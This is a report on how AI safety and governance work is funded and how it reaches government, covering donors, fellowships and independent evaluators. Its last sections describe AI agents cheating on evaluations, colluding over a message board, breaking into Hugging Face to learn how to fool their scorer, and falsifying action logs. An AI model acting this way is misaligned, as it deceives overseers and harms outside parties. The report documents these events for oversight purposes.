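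If the table's figures are right, Coefficient's share of the money will fall from 72% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. That is still a lot for one organisation. Coefficient has itself described its share as concentrated and asked other donors to correct its "blind spots" and make new bets. It is also becoming less dependent on one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Tuna says that other donors supplied over $200 million of what Coefficient directed in 2025 across all causes.

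Many of Coefficient's leading grantees limit the share of their budget they take from a single source. If a nonprofit accepts no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each new dollar from another donor lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. With a limit of 40%, each new dollar lets it accept another 67 cents (0.4/0.6). Coefficient presents this to other donors as a kind of matching offer. But if a nonprofit at its 50% limit loses $1 million from another donor, it must also give up $1 million from Good Ventures or break its own rule.

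In December 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* reported that Coefficient was not funding, or not fully funding, probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States because the think tanks did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. That seems prudent for a think tank that advises a European ministry, but there are few other funders of comparable size.

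The field lost a large donor in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had launched the fund that February to pay for work on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. By September it had committed about $160 million. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud.

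Grantees still waiting for payment lost money they had been promised, and they had often already hired people because they expected it. Those who had been paid could face demands to return the money, because American law lets a bankrupt company's estate recover some gifts made before the collapse, even if the charity knew nothing of the fraud. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects in the field, agreed to repay about $27 million. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, chose to return $1.25 million. Coefficient invited grantees who had lost funding to apply to it for help, which rescued some of them but also made the field more dependent on Coefficient.

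How long a nonprofit has to adjust to losing a donor depends on its reserves. Suppose a nonprofit spends $4 million a year, gets $3 million of it from one donor and has $2 million in the bank. If the donor leaves, the nonprofit can keep spending at the same rate for eight months. If it halves its spending at once, the gap shrinks to $1 million a year and the reserves last two years, but it loses about half its staff. Directors who hope to find a new donor are tempted to wait, but the longer they wait, the deeper the eventual cuts.

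Donors can also withdraw in an orderly way. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, which affected Lightcone Infrastructure, the operator of the discussion site LessWrong, among others. Lightcone asked the public for donations and stayed open. In 2026 it announced a small fund, with initial money from donors including Tallinn and Moskovitz.

A fall in the price of AI shares is a newer danger. TNW points out that much of the expected money consists of shares in the companies that the nonprofits examine, so a crash would shrink many nonprofits' budgets at once. Having more donors offers little protection if they all hold Anthropic stock.

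### How much will the AI fortunes add?

Nan Ransohoff, who heads public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known estimate of this money in May 2026. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools:

- The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. She assumed that they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion, which makes the pledge worth about $90 billion.
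- Anthropic's employees had promised shares to charity, and the company matches such gifts. An earlier estimate put this at $20 billion to $40 billion when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling it up gives $51 billion to $103 billion, and she used $60 billion.

These total $370 billion, and if the donors spent 10% of it each year, they would give $37 billion a year. If the companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15%, they would give $111 billion a year, which she rounds down to about $100 billion. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so even $37 billion would increase that by about 6%.

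Her estimate depended on the companies' share prices and on whether they listed on a stock exchange, which would let people sell. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI has not listed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), by 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered its target because investors were less interested than it had hoped.

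| Pool | Ransohoff, May 2026 | At late November 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $325 billion |
| Anthropic's founders (80% pledge) | $90 billion | $118 billion |
| Anthropic's employees, with company match | $60 billion | $70 billion |
| Total | $370 billion | $513 billion |
| 10% of the total | $37 billion | $51 billion |

The right-hand column values the pledges at Anthropic's closing price of $87.64 on 23 November. It assumes that OpenAI gets its target valuation and that the foundation still owns 26%. It leaves out Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund, to which the company gave 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion at that price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set no timetable for spending it.

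The founders' pledge shows that these totals are a poor guide to actual giving. In January 2026 Forbes put each founder's wealth at $3.7 billion, so 80% for all seven came to about $21 billion. The pledge was worth nearly $80 billion by late October (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) and $112 billion at the listing price, although the promise had not changed. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, and many employees have to wait until spring 2027.

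Critics have mostly disputed the 10% annual giving rate. Nick Allardice, who runs the charity GiveDirectly, notes that very rich people usually give away about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $4.4 billion a year, about an eighth of Ransohoff's figure. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) supports his view and quotes the journalist Michael Kavate, who could think of only two major billionaires, MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney, who had consistently spent 10% or more of their fortunes a year.

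Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, gave a similar range of 1% to 1.5% in a public debate with Berger, which the magazine Asterisk printed as *What should we do about all this AI money?*. He worries particularly about donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on. The firms that run them earn fees on the money that stays in the accounts. Berger replied that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted a figure of about 15% to 20% but pointed out that nobody publishes figures for individual accounts, so some may sit untouched for decades.

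The 1.2% rate describes what people give from their private wealth, so it fits only part of Ransohoff's total. More than half of the $370 billion already belongs to a nonprofit, and much of the employees' share is in donor-advised funds or promised to charity, so it makes more sense to estimate each pool separately. American private foundations must pay out about 5% a year. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is legally a public charity, but Berger suspects that it will become a private foundation. At 5%, it would give $11 billion a year. If the employees' funds paid out the usual 20%, they would add $12 billion, and the founders would add about $1 billion at Allardice's rate, for a total of $24 billion a year. If the OpenAI Foundation instead gave only the $1 billion it has pledged for 2026 and the employees gave 5%, the total would be about $5 billion.

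Donors who work in AI might break the pattern. Many of them expect AI to transform the world within a decade or so, and Reich agrees that people who believe this have good reason to give quickly. Berger, who runs an organisation that stands to receive some of the money, does not think 10% is "a crazy assumption", though he stresses that the range of outcomes is very wide. The historical record supports the sceptics, and so far the evidence against them consists of pledges.

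Even if the low figure of $5 billion a year is right, AI safety would receive $500 million a year if a tenth of it went to the field, nearly as much as the whole field received in 2025. For a small nonprofit, the timing of gifts is therefore a bigger risk than the disputed total. A nonprofit that hires in expectation of gifts that arrive two years late would be in much the same position as the Future Fund's grantees in 2022.

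### Why does China have so few independent AI safety groups?

China has enough rich people to fund a field like this. Forbes counts 539 Chinese billionaires worth a total of $2.2 trillion, and 989 American billionaires worth $8.4 trillion. The Americans have nearly four times as much wealth, but American charities received about 27 times as much as Chinese ones in 2023 ($557 billion against $21 billion), so wealth explains only a small part of the gap in giving.

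ChinaTalk puts much of the blame on two laws from 2016. The Charity Law gave charities a clearer legal status and tax benefits, but requires them to register, disclose their finances and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wanted private money to help fund services it had approved, such as schools and hospitals, and did not want donors to set political priorities. The second law requires foreign nonprofits, including any American foundation that wants to fund AI safety research in Beijing, to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities. According to the researcher Shawn Shieh, many Chinese nonprofits that had received 80% to 90% of their money from abroad were getting that share from domestic sources within a few years.

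Giving habits also play a part. Companies supplied 77% of Chinese donations in 2023 and individuals 22%, whereas in the United States companies supplied 7% and individuals 67%. A company that depends on official goodwill has little reason to fund a group that might embarrass the government. Scandals at large charities have made ordinary Chinese people wary of giving, and the country's biggest individual donors favour education.

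As a result, the state pays for most Chinese work on AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety, but it also builds its own models. China's counterpart to the American and British testing institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people already employed at universities and state-backed laboratories, and has no staff or budget of its own. Some of this research is good, and the researchers may have easier access to officials than an American nonprofit does. But they have almost no source of funding for questions that neither the government nor a company considers important.

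## What do the grants pay for, and how does the work reach government?

Donors who fund AI policy work mostly pay for people's time. GovAI spent about 60% of its 2025 budget on staff, and fellowship programmes pay the salaries of people working in government offices.

### What do policymakers get from the nonprofits?

Research groups answer questions that officials have no time to study. For example, GovAI compared the cost of building and running a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates. American companies were increasingly interested in the Emirates, and an official deciding whether to let them send advanced chips there would want to know if lower costs were the reason. The estimated total costs were about the same, so the companies probably have other motives, such as subsidies or the business they hope to win. GovAI calls the estimates provisional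 because nobody had yet built a data centre that large in the Emirates.

GovAI started inside Oxford University, and 2025 was its first full year as an independent organisation. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024, and finished with 40 full-time staff. Its main funders were Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Congress gave the American testing centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, less than GovAI spent in 2025.

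Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy. Its work includes translating Chinese policy and technical documents, which few congressional offices could do for themselves.

Legal analysts can tell officials what existing law already allows. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank formerly called the Legal Priorities Project, published a survey of American laws that the government could use to oversee frontier models. One is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Biden used it in his 2023 executive order to make developers report on their largest training runs, so he did not need a new law from Congress.

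Legal advice also helps with new laws. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. If Congress ordered an agency to test "dangerous" models without defining the word, a company could ask a court to define it more narrowly than the agency had.

Congress also needs to know what a new institution would cost. IFP, which Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp founded in 2022 and Coefficient helps fund, broke down its $84 million estimate for the testing centre by task. A congressional aide who thinks that is too much can see which work a smaller budget would cut.

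Other grants pay to train people to write proposals of this kind. More than 3,700 people applied to one programme, the Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The federation chose a group of them to work on AI safety that autumn.

One of the group's proposals would change the June 2026 executive order on classified testing of AI's hacking ability. Under the order, the NSA helps write the tests, and its director decides which models are "covered frontier models". The government asks developers to give it up to 30 days' access to those models before releasing them to "trusted partners", a term the order does not define. The proposal would have research centres that already work for the Pentagon, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests and report whether each model exceeds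 the threshold. The NSA director would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, so that the government could not simply favour companies it already knew.

The proposal estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year, at least three times what Congress gives the testing centre. AI companies could not pay the research centres, so the centres would not depend on them financially. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay for the work, so the testers would still depend on the department whose decisions they were checking. An official could still start work from the proposal, because it names the agencies, the steps and the likely cost.

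Donors also pay for outside measurement and investigation by METR, Epoch AI and Redwood Research.

### How does a proposal become a grant?

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, invited work on six subjects:

- technical tools for governance, such as ways to test models or protect their weights
- detailed proposals for government policy
- policies that frontier AI companies could adopt or that governments could require of them
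- international agreements
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategic analysis, such as forecasts of how quickly AI might improve

The work also had to address catastrophic risks from AI, so a study of bias in automated hiring would probably not have qualified.

Suppose a legal scholar wanted $500,000 a year for two years to find out which federal agencies could already order companies to submit unreleased models for testing. She would first have sent Coefficient an expression of interest, which it suggested should take no more than an hour. At this stage it looked mainly at an applicant's record and judgement, and at whether the project could plausibly reduce the risk. It aimed to reply within three weeks and expected to answer most applicants within one.

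If Coefficient was interested, she would typically have spent another two to six hours on a full proposal and waited up to three more weeks. A staff member would then have investigated the project, discussed changes with her and settled the budget. The money could have come from Good Ventures or one of more than 20 other philanthropists who take Coefficient's recommendations.

Coefficient usually preferred to start with grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and to consider renewing them once it had seen results. It advised people who needed less than $200,000 a year to try other funders first. It set a higher standard for general support, which an organisation can spend as it likes, than for funding a single project. It also preferred researchers who worked with an established institution.

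Under these terms, the scholar would have spent at most about seven hours applying before the investigation began. The terms were harder on newcomers without a track record or institutional backing. Coefficient also told applicants that familiarity with its outlook on AI would probably improve their chances, although it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff.

Two months after the call closed, Coefficient still had two AI programmes that took applications at any time, according to *Event Recap* (2026) from TDAI, a research institute at Ohio State University. One paid for training and other efforts to build the field, and the other helped individuals move into AI safety careers.

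### Who pays a fellow who works in Congress?

A policy fellow does much the same work as other staff in a government office, but a nonprofit pays the salary. TechCongress has placed technologists in Congress since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places people in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Open Philanthropy incubated Horizon's fellowship and gave almost $3 million for its 2022 class, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Open Philanthropy had also advertised a technology policy fellowship under its own name, with places at think tanks such as CSET.

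Rutgers advertised Horizon's terms for fellows starting in 2027, and TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* gives the terms of its early-career programme for the same year.

| | Horizon | TechCongress, early-career |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $78,000 to over $190,000 a year | $6,500 a month, or $78,000 a year |
| Length | One to two years | Ten months |
| Host offices | Congress, executive branch, think tanks | Congress |
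| Who pays | Horizon | TechCongress |
| Who directs the work | Host office | Host office |

Horizon's fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Nearly all find a place, and most get more than one offer, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

Fellows give legislators free labour, much as lobbyists do in Hall and Deardorff's model. The senator in the earlier example had 200 hours of staff time to spare, and a fellow who works 40 hours a week for ten months would add about 1,700. Unlike a trade association, which offers help with a particular bill, a fellow does the work the senator's office assigns. The programmes still affect policy by choosing who becomes a fellow and what the training covers.

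Congress has conflict-of-interest rules for people who work in its offices but are paid by someone else. House guidance bars fellows from duties that would benefit the organisation paying them, except through what the fellows learn. In the Senate, an outsider who works full-time in an office for more than 90 days a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars fellows on loan to executive agencies from working on matters that affect their employer's finances. None of these rules would stop a fellow from working on an AI bill just because a donor to the fellowship had strong views about AI.

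TechCongress' *About Us* states that it takes no money from companies, gets no more than 25% of its budget from any one funder, and gives funders no say over who becomes a fellow or where fellows go. It has recently placed equal numbers of fellows with Republicans and Democrats. Horizon refuses both corporate and government money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026).

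Horizon's funding is more concentrated. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon in tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds for many people, so the filings do not show whose money it was. Horizon's annual revenue is about $13.1 million, according to Granted AI's *Horizon Institute For Public Service*.

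Horizon also makes grants. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress, so the three programmes are financially linked.

TechCongress had placed nearly 140 people by June 2026, including 15 that January. According to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*, 30 of the first 123 had become permanent congressional staff, or about a quarter. TechCongress says over two-thirds stay in the public sector, in Congress or elsewhere.

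In a notice for its 2026 fellowship, Horizon reported that all its alumni had gone on to policy jobs, public service or graduate programmes, according to PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. By July 2026, it was advertising in a notice at Binghamton University that over 90% went on to policy or government jobs. Policy jobs include posts at think tanks, so we can't tell from either figure how many alumni work for the government.

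### How does the work reach the official who decides?

The most direct way to inform government is to place someone inside it. Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), an evaluation for TechCongress, draws on interviews with ten fellows and seven of their supervisors. Seven fellows had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, and six had worked on hearings. Only two had worked on bills, which take longer and are harder to learn to write.

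Both groups also valued having fellows at meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, where they could question technical claims that other staff might have accepted. This only partly reduces an office's dependence on companies, because a fellow may notice that a company's account of its safeguards makes no sense but cannot check how well those safeguards work on an unreleased model.

One fellow with policy experience doubted that technical knowledge was the main reason for their success, and credited being "an activist more than a technologist". The fellow thought the skill that mattered was breaking a problem into parts that Congress could act on. A donor who wants research to affect policy may therefore need to pay for people who know how Congress works as well as for AI experts.

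Researchers can also brief officials privately or testify at a hearing. In a private briefing, officials can ask questions they would be embarrassed to ask in public. Testimony is on the record, so companies and other experts can challenge it. In September 2024, Helen Toner of CSET, a former OpenAI board member, testified to a Senate subcommittee about overseeing AI companies.

Anyone can also comment on an agency's draft rule, but each comment competes with many others. The Trump administration received more than 10,000 comments when it asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, and it did not have to answer them because the plan was not a binding rule.

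Some researchers help write official documents. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, helped draft the EU's Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models as a vice-chair. The code sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Other GovAI staff advised the European Commission's research centre on the Act's scope.

Nonprofits also lend staff to governments. GovAI has seconded people to Britain's technology department and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and Anderljung was once seconded to the UK Cabinet Office. These placements help officials who have nobody to ask about AI, and the researchers learn which proposals an official could carry out.

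### What did RAND do for the 2023 executive order?

RAND's work on Biden's October 2023 executive order is the best-known case of grant-funded experts helping to write American AI policy. RAND does much of its research for the US government, but Politico reported that in 2023 it also received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had been closely involved in writing the order. Its sources were a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. A RAND spokesman confirmed that staff, including senior researcher Jeff Alstott, had taken part. Alstott and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had both worked in Biden's White House, so they already knew how it operated and many of the people there. Before that, Matheny had been CSET's first director.

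RAND confirmed that it helped write the order, but we know much less about what difference it made. Politico noted that the order's reporting requirements for powerful models closely matched Open Philanthropy's priorities. But officials may have already wanted those requirements and asked RAND to help because its researchers agreed with them. Without the successive drafts, outsiders cannot tell which provisions RAND suggested or whether officials would have included them anyway.

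Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had begun to require reports from developers in early 2024, but it had not finished the rule it proposed that September to make them quarterly. California and New York later used the order's 10²⁶-operation threshold in their own laws on frontier models. That is a lasting effect of RAND's work only if RAND proposed the threshold, which nobody has established.

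### Do the grants change policy?

Grantees can easily count what they produce. GovAI lists 28 papers and reports for 2025. It received about 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and about 60% of past fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. These numbers show that GovAI is busy and that many people want to work in the field, but not whether its work changed any decisions.

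TechCongress credits its fellows with helping to draft a House report on technology monopolies and with passing the OPEN Government Data Act, which requires agencies to publish data in formats that computers can read. But legislation has many contributors, and TechCongress has a reason to emphasise its fellows' part. The 2018 evaluation does not settle how much they contributed, because Shorr wrote that it was not meant to judge performance or probe for weaknesses. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, found it too early to judge confidently how Horizon's fellowship affects careers.

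There is better outside evidence that fellowships in general lead people into government. *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?*, from Harvard's People Lab, covers more than 2,000 applicants to four American programmes. It compares fellows with finalists who did not take part, adjusting for pre-existing differences between the two groups. In the year after the programme, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job. The gap then shrank but was still significant eight years after the fellowship began.

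If TechCongress had an effect of the same size, about 42 of its nearly 140 fellows would have had a government job the next year because of the fellowship. The other former fellows in government would probably have got there anyway. But the study did not include TechCongress or Horizon, and their effect may be smaller. One of the four programmes it did include, the Presidential Management Fellows Program, put people directly into federal jobs that could become permanent without their having to compete again, while congressional fellows usually have to find a new job when their funding ends.

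More experts in government would help close the capacity gap even if none of them changed a law. Showing that they also changed policy would require knowing what officials would have done without them. Official documents sometimes show that officials relied on a nonprofit's work. Senator Hawley's letter to OpenAI, for example, drew on an assessment by METR, but he might still have opened an investigation using press reports alone.

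Seven of the ten placements in Shorr's sample came about because of the office's committee work, so those offices probably already had more to do with technology than most. Comparing offices that have fellows with all those that don't would therefore be misleading. It would be fairer to compare them with offices that asked for a fellow and did not get one.

Even that study would need many fellows. Suppose 20% of the offices without a fellow introduced a serious AI bill within two years, and having a fellow raised the share to 35%. Researchers would need about 140 offices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is about as many fellows as TechCongress has ever placed, and most of them arrived before Congress paid much attention to AI.

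## Can independent evaluators replace what companies say?

A few nonprofits specialise in measuring AI progress. Officials use their figures partly because they don't come from AI companies. But often only the companies have what evaluators need to measure.

### What can evaluators learn without a company's help?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself can keep working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6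 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

METR can test any model that the public can use, but it usually works with the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, and METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

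Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how much computation companies use to train their models. When a company keeps the figure secret, Epoch can multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the company achieves in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, would do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

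Outsiders can estimate the number of chips from permits and satellite photographs. Epoch, for example, counts a data centre's cooling units, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Outsiders usually have to guess how fast the chips ran and for how long. If the company ran them at 30% to 50% of top speed for 60 to 150 days, the total could be between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. An official could safely conclude that the run passed the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order, but could not say much about how good the model would be.

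Epoch also combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch assumes that each model has a single level of ability and each benchmark a level of difficulty, and finds the levels that best fit all the published results. This lets Epoch compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 73% on one benchmark and model B scores 73% on another. If a third model scores 50% on A's benchmark but only 27% on B's, then B's benchmark is harder and B is the better model.

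The index can include only models with published scores. Anthropic keeps its own version, which also includes its unreleased models, and in autumn 2026 it let METR use the data. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this was higher than the 1.7 in an earlier system card because METR included models Anthropic had not yet released. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but the internal models ruled that out.

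The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly collects forecasts about AI from a panel of several hundred computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI company staff, along with "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. Each question has a deadline and a test for deciding what happened, so FRI can later score the answers. FRI doesn't need companies' permission to do this, but most panellists have to judge from released models, and those who work at AI companies may not be free to use what they know.

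In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported reaching that level in July 2025. One such miss could be chance, but the forecasters also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks in the tournament.

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, models when AI could automate AI research. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. Its forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate when the horizon will be long enough for AI to do a top programmer's job. They also account for feedback, since AI that speeds up research speeds up its own improvement. Outsiders have to guess the size of this effect. According to Mowshowitz, METR's findings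 at Anthropic put AI progress several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

| | Inputs that only companies hold | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Unreleased models, records of internal use | Foundations and individual donors, UK AISI, a small European AI Office contract |
| Epoch AI | Length and efficiency of training runs, scores of unreleased models | Mainly Coefficient Giving, with some paid projects for companies |
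| Forecasting Research Institute | What panellists at AI companies cannot share | Coefficient Giving and other donors |
| AI Futures Project | How much AI speeds up AI research | Charitable grants and donations |

### Why did one model get three scores?

An evaluator can fail to get a usable number even with a company's help. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

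The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way a tester scores cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it without cheating three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 70% if the tester counts it as success, and 50% if the tester drops the four cheating attempts. Depending on the scoring, the task is beyond the model's horizon, within it or exactly on it.

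METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure probably underrates a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and it relies on METR catching every cheat. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, and puts the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs up to 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might get different figures for the same model.

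An official who used these numbers to forecast when models will have a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work, would get very different dates. If the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, it would take about 21 months starting from 11.3 hours and about seven months starting from 71 hours. If the horizon is already 270 hours, models have passed that point.

Although METR's own measurement failed, it still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

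METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed and reported similar behaviour inside the company. A later model that misbehaved less might be safer, or merely better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR wrote that a tester cannot tell which by examining the model before release, and needs deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

### Who paid for FrontierMath?

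In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch revised its paper to disclose that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. OpenAI had commissioned the problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions. Several mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known this.

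Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with its contributors. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. There is no evidence that it broke the promise, but outsiders had no way to check. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems, less than OpenAI had reported. The gap does not prove cheating, because OpenAI had used a different version of o3, probably with more computation, and a different set of problems.

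Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It also withheld the solutions to 50 of the 300 problems from OpenAI, so it could look for signs that a model had trained on the rest. Comparing scores on the two sets would reveal only a large effect. If a model scored 40% on the other 250 problems, a score of 20% on the 50 would be unlikely to be due to chance, but a score of 30% could easily be luck.

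### What did investigators learn inside OpenAI?

METR avoids this kind of conflict by refusing payment, but it still depends on companies for access. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best test so far of how much an outsider can learn through such access. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, according to Fortune (2026).

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, answered seven questions that they had agreed on with OpenAI. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR, so the two organisations' names on the report do not represent two separate checks.

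The incident began on 8 July, when OpenAI started a hacking test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, break into a target program through one particular flaw, and retrieve a secret string as proof. Roughly 30% to 40% of the targets could not be broken into that way. Agents given those targets looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages, and began to leave messages there.

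By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the secret strings, but they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any string they had obtained the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

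This changed the public account. After OpenAI's first disclosure, The Decoder had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. A government might respond to such theft by securing the answers, but that would not have removed the motive the investigators found. The investigators also found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified entries, in which an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases they found were small tests of the technique.

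OpenAI first offered the investigators two days in its offices and about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. It invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had noted in their drafts. By the end they had spent six days there, questioned nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts. To test whether the set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. This is a good check, although OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the message board data.

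Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. They could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The transcripts were so long that they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They caught Sol making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

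OpenAI's terms also excluded much of what a regulator would want to know, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. Agents had used similar message boards in training since May, but the terms excluded that too.

### What do evaluators accept in return for access?

METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but this rule does not exclude other donors whose wealth rises with AI valuations. Its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, and the Pew and Packard foundations. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which made the $36.6 million grant mentioned earlier.

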